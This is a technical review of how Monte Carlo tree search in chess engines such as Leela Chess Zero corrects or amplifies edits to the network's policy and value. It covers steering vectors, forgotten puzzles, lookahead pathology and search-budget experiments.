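At a position below some root move, one player may have two continuations with equal priors and equal true values. One leads to the feature, which then stays, and the other rules it out. An unedited search would split its visits evenly between them, but with the edit, the visits follow the distorted values. For b = 0.1 and c = 1.745, the visit-share formula from the previous section gives the following average shifts.

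| Visits to the position | White decides | Black decides |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.063 | 0.037 |
| 800 | 0.078 | 0.022 |
| 10,000 | 0.092 | 0.008 |

If White decides whether the feature appears, more search amplifies the edit. The raised values make the search visit positions with the feature more often, and those visits raise the average further, so the shift approaches the full 0.1. White would then accept the feature even if it made White's position worse by up to 0.1, or five percentage points of expected score. If Black decides, the search absorbs the edit, because Black's nodes use the same distorted values with the sign reversed and Black avoids the feature.

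Suppose Black would otherwise allow the feature, and would lose d in true value by avoiding it. In the edited search, Black loses b by allowing the feature and d by avoiding it, so the line ends up overrated for White by the smaller of the two. With b = 0.1 and d = 0.03, the overrating settles at 0.03. The line is still overrated even though Black avoids the feature inside the tree, because an actual opponent, who plays without the edit, has no reason to give up the 0.03.

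Features also differ in how long they last. A locked pawn structure may persist through thousands of positions below a move, so nearly every evaluation includes the bonus, whereas a check lasts for one ply and its bonus is diluted by all the positions that follow. The bonus can also depend on which side is to move. A vector that raises the value whenever the side to move has a passed pawn gives White's passed pawn a bonus only at White's nodes, about half the evaluations. To give it the full bonus, the edit must also lower Black's value at Black's nodes when White has the pawn.

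### Selection of overrated positions

The effect of a real edit will vary across positions, rather than being exactly b in one set and zero in the rest. A steering vector might raise the value by 0.1 on average, but shift it by 0.25 in one position and -0.05 in the next. The average shift behaves like one of the constant bonuses above. The variation around it causes a separate problem, because the search favors moves whose values happen to be too high.

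Suppose ten root moves are equally good and the network's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. The move that looks best is the one with the highest error, so it is overrated by about 1.54s on average, or 0.15 if s is 0.1. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. It grows slowly with the number of moves, from 0.56s for two to 2.04s for thirty.

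Searching further below the chosen move reduces the overrating if the errors in the new evaluations are independent of the first error. If a move scores 0.15 too high on its first visit and the errors on the next nine positions average zero, its mean after ten visits is only 0.015 too high. The extra visits go where they are most useful, because the search keeps visiting an overrated move until its Q falls. Playing the most visited move also helps, because a single lucky evaluation can't give a move the most visits.

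Averaging overrates a position less than minimax does. Minimax backs up only the highest of ten evaluations, which is too high by 1.54s on average, while an average over ten moves with one visit each has no expected overrating. This advantage shrinks as the search concentrates its visits on the moves that look best, because the average then approaches the maximum. Selection also repeats at every node where a player has a choice. It raises the estimate at White's nodes and lowers it at Black's, but these effects may not cancel if one player has many choices and the other has mostly forced replies.

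All of this assumes that the errors below a move are independent of each other. Positions after the same move usually share a pawn structure, a material balance and often the placement of most pieces, so an edit that overrates one of them will probably overrate many. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two positions below the same move. The standard deviation of the error in the move's mean after n evaluations is then

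s · √(ρ + (1 - ρ) / n)

If ρ is 0 and each of the ten moves gets 100 visits, the best-looking move is overrated by 0.15s. If ρ is 0.25, it is overrated by 0.78s, and unlimited visits reduce this only to 0.77s. Half of the original overrating therefore remains when positions below a move share a quarter of their error variance. The feature bonus that White can keep is the extreme case, in which all positions below a move have the same error and averaging removes none of it.

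*Empirical Error Bounds for Monte Carlo Search* (Mern and Kochenderfer, 2021) gives a bound on how likely a search is to overestimate a value, and separates it into the same two parts. The sampling term shrinks with more visits, but the term for biased evaluations at the end of each line does not. Errors shared between root moves are relatively harmless because they cancel when the search chooses between those moves.

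Different move orders can lead to the same position, so some positions lie below several root moves. Czech and colleagues store each of these positions once. When a move's Q differs from the stored value of such a position by more than 0.01, their search passes a correction up without calling the network again. If searching through one move order lowers the value of an overrated position, the lower value reaches the other move orders sooner. The same mechanism would spread an edited value that no further search has corrected.

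Underrated moves don't get the extra visits that overrated ones attract. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's self-play search on the 8,648 puzzles that the policy gets wrong, with a median of 861 visits before the search stopped. The search failed to rank the right move first in only 49. In most of those, the value head scored the position after the right move as losing, and the search gave the move few visits. These value errors arose in training, but an edit that makes a good move look bad could survive in the same way, even if positions deeper in the line would have revealed the mistake.

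### One edit that moves policy and value together

If a trunk edit raises both a move's prior and the value of the positions after it, the higher prior directs more visits to that move, and the higher values remove some of the evidence that would have shifted visits to other moves.

In the previous section, an edit gave root move A a prior of 0.95 and B a prior of 0.05, although B was better by 0.2. B overtook A after 247 visits. Suppose the same edit also raises every evaluation below A by b for White and leaves those below B unchanged. B's lead is then 0.2 - b.

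| Value shift in favour of A | B's remaining lead | Visits until B overtakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 247 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 440 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 990 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 3,950 |
| 0.20 | 0 | never |

With equal priors, a value shift of 0.15 would not change the program's move, because B would still look better by 0.05. The policy shift alone would delay B by 247 visits. Together they delay it by 3,950, or by about 7,900 with Leela's growing c. At a value shift of 0.20, the moves look equal and A keeps 95% of the visits at any budget. With a larger value shift, A's share grows with more search, so the search amplifies the combined edit even though it would have absorbed the policy shift alone.

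The two parts of the edit also reinforce each other deeper in the tree. In the earlier example, Black's rook sacrifice has a prior of 0.01 after the edit, and the visible alternative is worth -0.3 to Black. Suppose the sacrifice is really worth -0.1. If the edit changes only the policy, the simple formula gives the sacrifice its first visit after about 296 visits, and that visit already returns a better value than the alternative's. If the edit also lowers Black's value by 0.3 in positions where Black is a rook down, the first visit returns -0.4, which is 0.1 worse than the alternative. If the search then needs 20 visits below the sacrifice to reach positions where Black has won the material back, the twentieth comes only after about 13,000 visits to the position where Black chooses.

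In 97.0% of the puzzles studied by Sandmann and colleagues that Leela's policy gets wrong, the value head does not share the error: it gives a higher winning chance to the position after the right move than to the one after the policy's choice. The search therefore gets good evidence against the policy's choice as soon as it tries the right move, which probably explains much of the fast recovery. A trunk edit that lowered both the prior of sacrifices and the value of the resulting positions would remove that evidence.

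It is difficult to predict from the policy alone whether a steering vector does this. Sandmann and colleagues calculated their vectors from the way the policy's preferences respond to changes in the trunk, so the method does not determine which way the value moves. One could find out by running the network on each position with and without the vector, and giving the search the policy from one run and the value from the other. Four searches at the same node budget would cover the unedited network, each part of the edit alone, and both together. If the program drops the edited move with either part alone but still plays it with both, the reinforcement is large enough to change its play.

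## Theorems and artificial games on evaluation errors under deeper search

The calculations so far used small trees with hand-picked values. Researchers have also proved general limits on how far evaluation errors can propagate up a tree and built artificial games in which searching longer leads to worse moves. This work applies only indirectly to edited networks, because most of it treats the errors as random noise in an unedited evaluation and much of it concerns search rules older than PUCT.

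### Limits on the error at the root

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, studied a search that runs to a fixed depth H and evaluates the positions there with a value function whose largest error is e. They proved that after n simulations the expected value at the root is wrong by at most

γ^H · e + O(n^(-1/2))

The second term comes from the limited number of simulations and shrinks towards zero as more are run, but the first term remains. In the first term, γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes a reward count for less with every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a search to depth 20 leaves 82% of the leaf error, and a search to depth 100 leaves 37%.

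All of that reduction comes from the discount. In chess, shogi and Go, a win counts the same however many moves it takes, so γ is 1 and the bound includes the full leaf error at every depth. The theorem also assumes a single decision maker and a bonus that differs somewhat from PUCT's. *On Reinforcement Learning for Turn-based Zero-sum Markov Games* (2020) extends the analysis to two opposing players.

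Discounting also shrinks the error carried forward in *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (2025), which bounds the value error over repeated rounds of search and training. Each round multiplies the old error by ρ and adds a new error ε. The factor ρ is γ^D, where γ is the discount factor and D is the search depth, times a constant for how well the training positions cover the game. If ρ is below 1, the total error settles at or below ε / (1 - ρ), but if ρ is 1, the bound rises by ε every round.

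A weaker result holds without discounting. Minimax, which backs up the best value for whichever side is to move, never enlarges the largest leaf error. Suppose an edit changes the evaluation of every leaf by at most e. Where White chooses, the best value can't rise by more than e, because no option rose by more than that. It can't fall by more than e either, because the option that was best is still available and has lost at most e. The same argument works for Black with the signs reversed, and it applies at every level of the tree, so the value at the root also changes by at most e.

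The edit can still change which move is chosen, because it may lower the best move's score by e and raise the runner-up's by e, which can reverse their order whenever they differ by less than 2e. An edit that never shifts an evaluation by more than 0.05 therefore can't make minimax prefer a move that the unedited search, at the same depth, scores more than 0.1 lower. The bound on the root value can't be tightened without further assumptions, since adding e to every evaluation in White's favor shifts the root by the full e. In board games, only finished positions can reduce the error as discounting does in the theorem, because their scores are exact.

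The proof works for averages only if the visits stay the same. In a PUCT search, the edit also changes which positions the average includes. A shift of 0.02 might send the search into a line whose evaluations are 0.3 lower, and the move's Q could then fall by much more than 0.02 until the search left that line. The minimax limit applies again only once the averages are close to the minimax values.

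This can take a very long time. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analysed a chain of D decisions in which stopping at once pays 1 - 1/D, stopping later pays less and less, and continuing to the end pays 1. With equal priors, AlphaZero's rule needs at least

2^(2^⌊D - 1 - 2 · log₂(cD)⌋)

simulations to reach the end, where c is the exploration constant times the prior of one half. For D = 20 and an exploration constant of 4, the formula gives 2^256, or about 10^77 (the paper's own worked example prints 2^2048), while breadth-first search would need about a million steps. The cause is the same squaring that made two hidden sacrifices in a row so expensive. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, by Coquelin and Munos, introduced the example for UCT, an older search rule that has no policy and adds a bonus of roughly c · √(log N / n) to the mean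 value of a move with n of its parent's N visits.

The result is a worst case, and a program can avoid it by never revisiting finished positions. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that such constructions don't explain why UCT plays Go well with realistic search budgets. But the constructions do show that we can infer little about an 800-node search from a guarantee that assumes unlimited simulations.

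### Deeper minimax and worse decisions

*Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) describes an infinite class of game trees on which deeper minimax search makes the decision more and more random, an effect now called lookahead pathology. Beal found a similar effect the same year in a simple mathematical model, where backed-up values were slightly less trustworthy than the evaluations themselves. Much of the early work used P-games, which are trees whose final positions are independently assigned wins or losses.

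To see how this can happen, suppose that each position has 30 moves and is either won or lost for the side to move, that a won position has exactly one winning move, and that the evaluation misjudges each position independently with a probability of 5%. A lost position then looks won if the evaluation misjudges any of the 30 positions that follow, and the probability of that is 1 - 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The last row of the table gives the result for a game in which every move in a won position wins.

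| Search | Lost positions misjudged | Won positions misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| One ply, one winning move | 79% | 1% |
| Two plies, one winning move | 29% | 56% |
| Two plies, every move wins | under 0.01% | 0.07% |

The same 5% error rate grows in one game and almost disappears in the other. Beal, and separately Bratko and Gams, concluded in 1982 that minimax succeeds in practice because neighbouring positions in real games have similar true values. Pearl doubted that chess has enough of this similarity, since a player can deliberately ruin almost any position at once. He instead credited the fact that games can end early, because evaluations are more reliable near a blunder or a trap and a deeper search finds more such places. Nau later proved that, for evaluation functions with certain properties, pathology occurs on every tree in which all positions have the same, sufficiently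 large number of moves. Luštrek, Gams and Bratko, in *Why Minimax Works*, offered an explanation for minimax's success that doesn't depend on similarity between neighbours.

*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) combined these explanations in simulations. Pathology was strongest when each position had many moves, nearby positions had little similarity, and the evaluation was coarse, taking only a few distinct values. The paper also reports pathological situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. A network's value output is very fine-grained, so coarseness should rarely be a problem for AlphaZero-style programs. Chess does, however, have many moves per position, and the similarity between nearby positions varies a lot.

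In *Search Versus Knowledge*, Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko ran the experiment closest to a deliberate value edit. They added normally distributed noise to every entry in a perfect table of the king and rook against king endgame, which gives the number of moves to mate for 28,056 positions. They then ran minimax on the corrupted table to depths of up to 32 plies. The backed-up values improved little or got worse when measured against the true values, even though the noise was symmetrical.

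The reason was that White picks the move that appears to mate fastest, so minimax tends to select entries that are too optimistic for White. Most of this bias appeared in the first two plies, and on average it affected all positions about equally, so it hardly changed the order of the moves. After Sadikov and colleagues subtracted it, the remaining error fell sharply with depth for tables with moderate noise. Play against a perfect defender also improved with depth, up to a plateau, as long as the noise had a standard deviation below three moves. With much heavier noise, White couldn't mate within the 50 moves allowed.

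In *Minimax, noisy evaluations, PUCT*, a forum post on chess programming, Jones worked out a simplified version with two moves per position, true values of zero and independent symmetrical noise. As the tree gets deeper, the root value tends towards the 61.8th percentile of the noise, which is 0.30 standard deviations too high if the noise is normal. Every deep tree tends to the same value, so here too the bias would cancel between root moves. Selecting overrated positions therefore harms the reported score more than the choice of move, provided the errors are independent and equally large everywhere, but a feature-specific edit meets neither condition.

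### Critical win-loss games

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether UCT has the same problem. They invented critical win-loss games, in which every position is a win for one of the players. If the side to move is losing, every move loses. If the side to move is winning, one randomly chosen move is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the others loses with a probability called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0, every move in a won position keeps the win, and at 1 only one does. The rate is the same for both players. The computer generates positions only when the search reaches them, so the games can be very large.

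To see whether chess looks like this, they sampled about 20,000 positions for each combination of depth (10 or 36 plies into the game) and sampling method (random moves or random choices among Stockfish's top three). They labeled each position won or lost by the sign of the score from a 20-ply Stockfish search, and labeled the moves from it the same way using 19-ply searches. About 40 to 50% of the positions had critical rates above 0.9. By ply 36, most rates were close to 0 or 1.

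These figures probably overstate how unforgiving chess is. The method has no draws, so a move that turns a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage counts as losing the game. Stockfish also ran with a contempt setting of 24, which shifts near-equal scores and may have pushed some of them across zero.

To get evaluations for the artificial game, Nguyen and Ramanujan had Stockfish score about 100,000 chess positions per sampling method without searching. They sorted the scores into two histograms, one for won positions and one for lost ones. Whenever the search reached a new position in the artificial game, the program drew a random score from the histogram that matched the position's true value. The two histograms overlap considerably, especially for positions from strong play, so a won position often gets a lower score than a lost one.

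Their Theorem 1 concerns games with a critical rate of 1. UCT with a budget of N nodes becomes pathological there, even with perfect evaluations, if its exploration constant is at least

√(N³ / (2 · log N))

This constant is about 8,500 for N = 1,000, so large that the exploration bonus outweighs any difference in value. UCT therefore always visits the least-visited move, builds the tree level by level, and averages over good and bad continuations alike.

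Their formulas for the share of won positions at each depth show what the averaging does. Directly after a winning and a losing root move, the shares are 100% and 0%. With critical rate r and b moves per position, each further ply multiplies the difference between the two shares by 1 - r · (1 - 1/b). For b = 30, this gives:

| Critical rate | Difference two plies further down | Difference four plies further down |
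|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

At a critical rate of 1, each complete level below the right move contains exactly one more won position than the same level below a wrong move. Random differences in the last, incomplete level can easily outweigh that. A search of ten nodes may still distinguish the right move clearly, but a search of ten thousand chooses almost at random.

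The experiments used both ordinary and large exploration constants. For each combination of settings, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games of depth 50, ran UCT with 10 to 100,000 iterations, and divided its accuracy at each budget by its accuracy at 10 iterations. A ratio below 1 means that more search made the decisions worse.

With a critical rate of 1, they found pathology in games of depth 200 and 2,000, and for every exploration constant, number of moves per position and source of evaluations they tried. At 0.9 it appeared mainly with many moves per position and a large exploration constant, and at 0.5 it was almost absent. With few exceptions, the results also held for evaluations taken from an Othello program. When they gave UCT the true value of every position, pathology remained only with high exploration.

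Minimax was also pathological in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above. UCT showed almost no pathology on classical P-games, but those games have to fit in memory and were much smaller. The ratio also doesn't measure how good the decisions were to begin with, so a pathological search can still choose better than one that improves steadily.

### Shallow traps

In real chess, UCT can miss a quick loss even with a large budget. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, define a level-k trap as a position, reached by a player's bad move, in which the opponent has a forced win of depth k. A minimax search of depth k + 1 from the position before the mistake finds the trap. In a sample of 200 grandmaster games, the player to move could fall into a trap of level 5 or less in about 12% of the positions after 47 plies.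 Ramanujan and colleagues argue that such traps are very rare in Go, where games seldom end abruptly.

For one board at each level, their UCT program gave the following values to the move it rated best and to the move into the trap. The correct value for the trap move is -1.

| Trap level | Best move according to UCT | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.083 | -0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | -0.012 |
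| 5 | -0.056 | -0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

For the deeper traps, the two values are almost equal. Ramanujan and colleagues then started the search from the trap itself, so that every iteration had to pass through it. UCT soon evaluated the level-3 trap as lost. At levels 5 and 7, its estimate generally stayed above -0.15 even after searching ten times as many nodes as minimax needed, although some runs at level 7 found the win. About 70% of UCT's iterations searched deeper than the level-5 win and about 95% searched deeper than the level-7 win, following promising lines past the point where the opponent could already have forced the result.

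### From UCT and random noise to edited networks

Nguyen and Ramanujan left selection rules other than UCT's for future work, so their results don't establish that PUCT is pathological. PUCT differs mainly in its use of a policy. If its exploration constant were huge, it would distribute visits in proportion to the priors instead of evenly. In a game with a critical rate of 1, where the only winning move has prior p, the difference between the right and the wrong root move would then be multiplied by p at each ply instead of by 1/b. With p = 0.6, 13% of the difference is left after four plies. If an edit lowers p to 0.1 at every node, only 0.01% is left.

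With a realistic constant, the values also affect how the search divides its visits. Suppose a position has one winning move with a prior of 0.6 and one losing move with a prior of 0.4. By the visit-share formula with c = 1.745, the losing move gets about 1% of 800 visits if the evaluations below the two moves differ by the full 2 points, but 17% if they differ by only 0.1. An edit that pulls all values towards zero would therefore make the search include more visits to bad moves in its averages, even if the positions stayed in the right order.

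The puzzle results of Sandmann and colleagues are evidence against ordinary pathology in Leela. The critical rate at the root of such puzzles is usually close to 1, yet Leela solved more of them with every increase in budget, with or without the edited readout. UCT without a policy might not have done so. Leela's trained policy and value head usually guide it to the forcing moves. An edit that suppresses those moves at every node removes some of that guidance. If the refutation of a trap needs two suppressed moves in a row, the delays compound as calculated earlier.

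Lookahead pathology also depends on errors being independent from position to position, whereas an edit tends to produce errors that related positions share. If the evaluation in the win-loss calculation above still had a 5% error rate, but misjudged either all or none of the positions below each root move, deeper search would leave the error rate at 5% until it reached finished games.

The direction of the error also matters. Suppose that each won position has three winning moves out of 30, and that an edit makes a random 5% of lost positions look won for the side to move but causes no other errors. Two plies of minimax reduce the share of lost positions that look won to 0.4%. If the edit instead makes only won positions look lost, at the same 5% rate, two plies raise the share that look lost to 48%. This fits an earlier result by Schrüfer, cited by Sadikov and colleagues, that to avoid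 pathology an evaluation must almost never underestimate the side to move. The contrast should be weaker under PUCT, which averages values where minimax takes the best one, but nobody appears to have measured it.

Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision accuracy against the search budget before relying on UCT in a new domain. For an edited network, these plots should cover quiet positions as well as puzzles, because the best moves in quiet positions often differ in value by less than 2e, even when the edit is small.

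## Leela Chess Zero with a changed policy readout

Nguyen and Ramanujan advise plotting decision accuracy against the search budget, and at least one study has done this for an edited network. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela at six budgets, with the original policy and with an edited one. They ran the experiment as a side check in a study of why the network sometimes computes a winning move internally and then outputs a different one.

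### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues obtained a full set of move probabilities for every layer of Leela by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero, keeping the normalisation steps in between, and feeding the result to the unchanged policy head. In one mate-in-two puzzle, the probabilities favour captures at the early layers, a queen check that loses the queen at layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The final output gives the correct knight sacrifice a probability of 87.5%.

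These policies get stronger in deeper layers, and most of the gain comes in the late layers. In a tournament without search, the second-to-last layer's policy reached 1,670 Elo and the final layer's reached 2,268. At that difference, the final policy would score about 97% against the other.

On some puzzles, however, an earlier layer ranks the right move first but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Their results imply that about 450 of 10,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess are forgotten, and that no layer solves about 690 others.

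In the larger set used for the search experiments, 87.3% of the forgotten solutions involve a sacrifice and 76.9% of the first moves are checks, but the network prefers a quiet move in 68.3% of cases. Much of the forgetting happens in the last feed-forward step, since the correct move is still ranked first just before it in 63.4% of forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most positions but wrong in these.

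The search experiments used 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones, all filtered for solutions that are hard to find without looking ahead. In the forgotten puzzles, the full network must also give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the right first move has been played, so only the first move is suppressed. In the unedited search, the player's own moves therefore can't cause the long delays calculated earlier for two hidden moves in a row, which makes the set fairly easy for the search to correct.

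### Results at six search budgets

Sandmann and colleagues ran the original network and the one with the edited readout in the standard Leela engine with default settings. To check that the engine was using the intended policies, they compared its top move at one node with that of their own implementation. The two agreed in at least 99.58% of puzzles, and the rest were near-ties. The table compares the results for forgotten puzzles, given earlier, with those for solved ones.

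| Nodes | 1 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 800 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, final layer | 0.0% | 53.7% | 78.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% | 99.1% |
| Forgotten, second-to-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 86.4% | 94.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Solved, final layer | 100% | 99.98% | >99.99% | >99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Solved, second-to-last layer | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| Share of the one-node gain left (forgotten) | 100% | 49% | 19% | 6% | 2% | under 1% |
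| Share of the one-node loss left (solved) | 100% | 6% | 2% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. At one node, the 0% on the forgotten puzzles and the 100% on the solved ones follow from how the sets were chosen, so the edit could not lower the first figure or raise the second.

At 8 nodes, the search has removed 94% of the edit's loss on solved puzzles but only about half of its gain on forgotten ones. The priors probably explain most of this difference. On solved puzzles, the edit lowers the right move's median probability from 0.795 to 0.469, which is still high enough for the search to visit the move early. On forgotten puzzles, it raises the median from 0.159 to 0.262, and without the edit the search starts from 0.159.

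The edit's benefit persists to larger search budgets when measured in nodes instead of puzzles. By interpolation between the budgets in the table, the unedited program needs about 27 nodes to match the edited one at 8, 73 to match it at 32, 310 at 128, and 1,430 at 800. The edit is thus roughly equivalent to multiplying the search budget by two to three, with some decline at the larger budgets. This is close to what the formula for a first visit predicts, since the wait is inversely proportional to the square of the prior, and (0.262 / 0.159)² is 2.7, or nearer 2 once the search has flattened the priors.

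The edit's overall effect on the program depends on the mix of puzzles. The two sets contain one forgotten puzzle for every 2.7 solved ones, but among the 10,000 Lichess puzzles the ratio is about 1 to 20. If the rates in the table held for that mix, the edited program would lose about 2,060 puzzles and gain about 200 at one node. At 8 nodes it would lose about 120 and gain about 100, and from 32 nodes losses and gains would be roughly equal. This estimate is rough because the sets used for the search are harder than the general one and leave out the puzzles that no layer solves. Still, it suggests that a policy edit that is very harmful without search can be nearly harmless on puzzles with a search of a few dozen nodes.

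### The part played by the value head

This recovery depends on the edit leaving the value head unchanged. Before the first move in the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives the player an average 21.6% chance of winning and 36.3% chance of losing, so, much like the policy, it gives little indication that a win is available. After the right move, the estimated chance of winning rises to 75.6%. For all other moves, the policy-weighted average is about 12%, calculated from the move-by-move figures in Sandmann and colleagues' paper.

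One visit to the right move is therefore usually enough to show that it is much better. On the scale from -1 to 1, the value rises from about -0.15 to between 0.51 and 0.76, depending on how the remaining probability splits between draws and losses. By the overtaking formula, a move that is better by 0.7 takes the lead after only about 20 visits, even if its prior is 0.05 and the worse move's is 0.95. Puzzles that take hundreds of nodes are presumably those where the right move has a very small prior or its advantage shows up only several moves later.

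The value head makes the same mistake as the policy in only 3% of forgotten puzzles, or about 260. The self-play search with the unedited network missed only 49 forgotten puzzles in all, so it must have found the right move in at least 200 of these 260. In those puzzles, evaluations of positions deeper in the line corrected the value head's first evaluation.

On average, this search gave the right move 93.1% of its visits. Stockfish confirmed that the right move wins in all 49 misses. The value head caused most of these misses.

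With the same unedited network, the default engine does worse at a similar budget, missing about 190 forgotten puzzles at 800 nodes. Some of the training searches ran longer, but their settings also guarantee every root move at least one visit. Many of the default engine's misses are therefore probably moves that it searched too little or not at all. A better prior can fix those misses, but it can't do much when the value head scores the right move too low after the search has visited it.

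The edited program also shows signs of this. At 2,048 nodes it misses about 60 forgotten puzzles, but it fails at every budget on only 38. So in around 20 puzzles it plays the right move with a smaller search and a wrong one with the largest. The unedited program does this in fewer than a dozen. The most likely explanation is that the edited policy chose the right move at first and the search then switched to another because of bad evaluations. Sandmann and colleagues don't analyse these cases, and there are too few to affect the averages.

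The search used in training also affects how long an edit would survive further training. By Leela's training loss, the second-to-last layer is closer to the search result than the final layer is in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles, but in only 7.3% of solved ones. If such positions came up often in training games, the policy would learn to play the sacrifices, but Sandmann and colleagues think these particular positions most likely never occurred. By the same reasoning, continued self-play should gradually undo a harmful policy edit, though only in the kinds of positions that self-play reaches and only as far as the value head rates the mistake as bad.

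### Quiet positions and whole games

Every puzzle in the experiment has one clearly winning move, which makes a policy edit about as easy to correct as possible. By the overtaking formula, search would take about 1,200 times as long to correct the same edit in a quiet position where the best two moves differ by 0.02 instead of 0.7. Each choice between such close moves matters less, but a program makes many of them in a game.

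Scoring only the first move misses another part of the edit's effect. The second-to-last layer's policy, which is about 600 Elo weaker in play without search, also guides the search at the opponent's nodes and at the player's later moves. Errors there could produce a wrong continuation or a wrong evaluation without changing the first move. Only full games with search would show the combined effect, and Sandmann and colleagues played their games without search.

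Forgotten puzzles also appear in several other Leela networks, of different sizes and from different training runs, but the search results come from a single network. A network with a weaker value head could well recover more slowly, even with the same error in its policy.

### Steering the trunk without search

Sandmann and colleagues also steered the trunk. They started from the hand-written terms that an old version of Stockfish used to score positions, such as king safety or the opponent's threats. For each term, they calculated how much the policy's moves tend to raise or lower it, then how the activations would have to change to alter that tendency. They averaged this change over 10,000 positions from computer games and all 64 squares to get one vector of 768 numbers, which they added at every square.

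The best setting reduced the weight the network gave to lowering the opponent's threats. It applies a vector to the second-to-last layer that is half as long as the average activation there. On 10,000 Lichess puzzles, where the network had to play the whole solution correctly, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before the change and failed 129 it had solved. None of these puzzles were used to choose the vector's strength, and random vectors tested in the same way did much worse.

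The same vector recovered 71.7% of the puzzles in the large forgotten set, compared with 43.7% for the changed readout. In the general set, steering solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer of the unsteered network had solved, so some of the new solutions do more than undo the last layer's mistake.

Steering at an earlier layer works almost as well. A vector at layer 2 that makes the network respond more strongly to the opponent's exposed king reached 92.1%, though it lost 186 puzzles that the network had solved before. In the forgotten puzzles it recovered, the intermediate layers behaved much as before, and about three quarters of the improvement appeared only in the last layer. The early vector thus seems to work mainly by weakening the final bias toward safe moves.

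All of these steering results come from the policy alone, without search. The unedited program already solves 78.3% of the forgotten puzzles with 32 nodes, more than the steered policy solves alone. With 800 nodes, it solves all but 2.2%. Testing steering with search on this set could therefore hardly show a large benefit, though it could show harm.

That harm would most likely come through the value head, which the vector also affects. If the vector made the network rate attacks more highly in general, it would raise both the prior and the value of sacrifices that don't work. It might instead make the evaluations after a correct sacrifice more accurate. The published solve rates don't show which of these happens.

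The vector would also act at the opponent's nodes, where it would reduce the weight given to the player's threats. The search might then look at good defensive replies later than it should, and overrate the player's attack until it found them. Sandmann and colleagues point out that puzzles favour this kind of steering, since the winning move is often a sacrifice or a forcing move. Ordinary positions would contain many more attacks that fail.

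### Steering single features

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* makes much finer edits to another Leela network, BT4. Its method splits the network's computation into many features, each responding to something specific on the board, and then strengthens, removes or copies individual features. One case study uses a position where White can checkmate in one move by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture.

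| Change | Probability of the mating move |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Remove White's g2 pawn from the board | 91.7% |
| Remove the feature that detects the g2 pawn | 90.6% |
| Make h7 look defended by Black's rook | 9.3% |
| Strongly suppress three features for the bishop's control of h7 | 0.7% |

The g2 pawn has nothing to do with the mate. The paper's explanation is that the network gives too much weight to defensive considerations connected with the pawn, which resembles the preference for safety in the forgotten puzzles. One position is little evidence for a general pattern, but it shows that a very small edit can change the policy substantially.

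A search would probably remove most of these differences. The mating move needs only one visit because its score is exact. At a prior of 28.8%, that visit should come within a few nodes. At 0.7%, with a gap of 0.3 to the leading move, the simple formula puts the first visit at about 600 nodes, or fewer once the search has flattened the priors. A short search could therefore still miss a mate in one after the last edit in the table. These are estimates, because the paper measures the edits by their effect on move probabilities.

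The same is true of the other steering work on chess networks. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* comes closest to involving the search, because it derives some of its vectors from AlphaZero's search trees by contrasting the line the search chose with lines it rejected. But it tests whether a vector has the intended effect by adding the vector to the activations and looking at the policy's move. *Playing Dumb* (2026) amplifies features tied to chess concepts in Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves, and measures how the predictions change.

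Poupart and colleagues found that activating their vectors for forks, pins and skewers together raised the typical probability of the right move by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.5 for a single vector. If a search used these probabilities as priors, the 2.2-fold increase would cut the number of simulations before the move's first visit to about a fifth. The researchers caution that such probabilities measure a preference for tactical moves, not playing strength.

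No published experiment appears to steer the trunk of a chess network during a search, or to compare an edit at the root with the same edit at every node. For the changed readout, the root-only and every-node versions are identical in a one-node search. In a larger search, the root-only version would keep the final layer's better policy for all replies and follow-up moves, and the forgotten puzzles were selected so that this policy predicts the follow-up. The root-only version should therefore solve at least as many of them as the every-node version. If it solved fewer, the second-to-last layer would have to be contributing useful moves deeper in the tree, perhaps sacrifices by the opponent that the final layer also suppresses.

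The experiment would need little compute, since all of the search experiments by Sandmann and colleagues took about half a day on a workstation with two graphics cards. Their code is public. To apply a vector at every node, one can build it into the network file, as they did with the changed readout. Applying it only at the root requires changing the engine and taking the precautions about stored evaluations described earlier.

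## Experiments with substituted or disturbed networks in other agents

Sandmann and colleagues changed Leela's policy but not its value head, and tested the result on puzzles where one move clearly wins. Researchers working with other programs have replaced the whole network, damaged both output heads at random, or looked for contradictions between policy and value that arose in training. Hardly any of them ran the same disturbed network at several search budgets, so we can learn more from their experiments about which disturbances survive a search of one size than about how fast a search removes them.

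### Human habits under search

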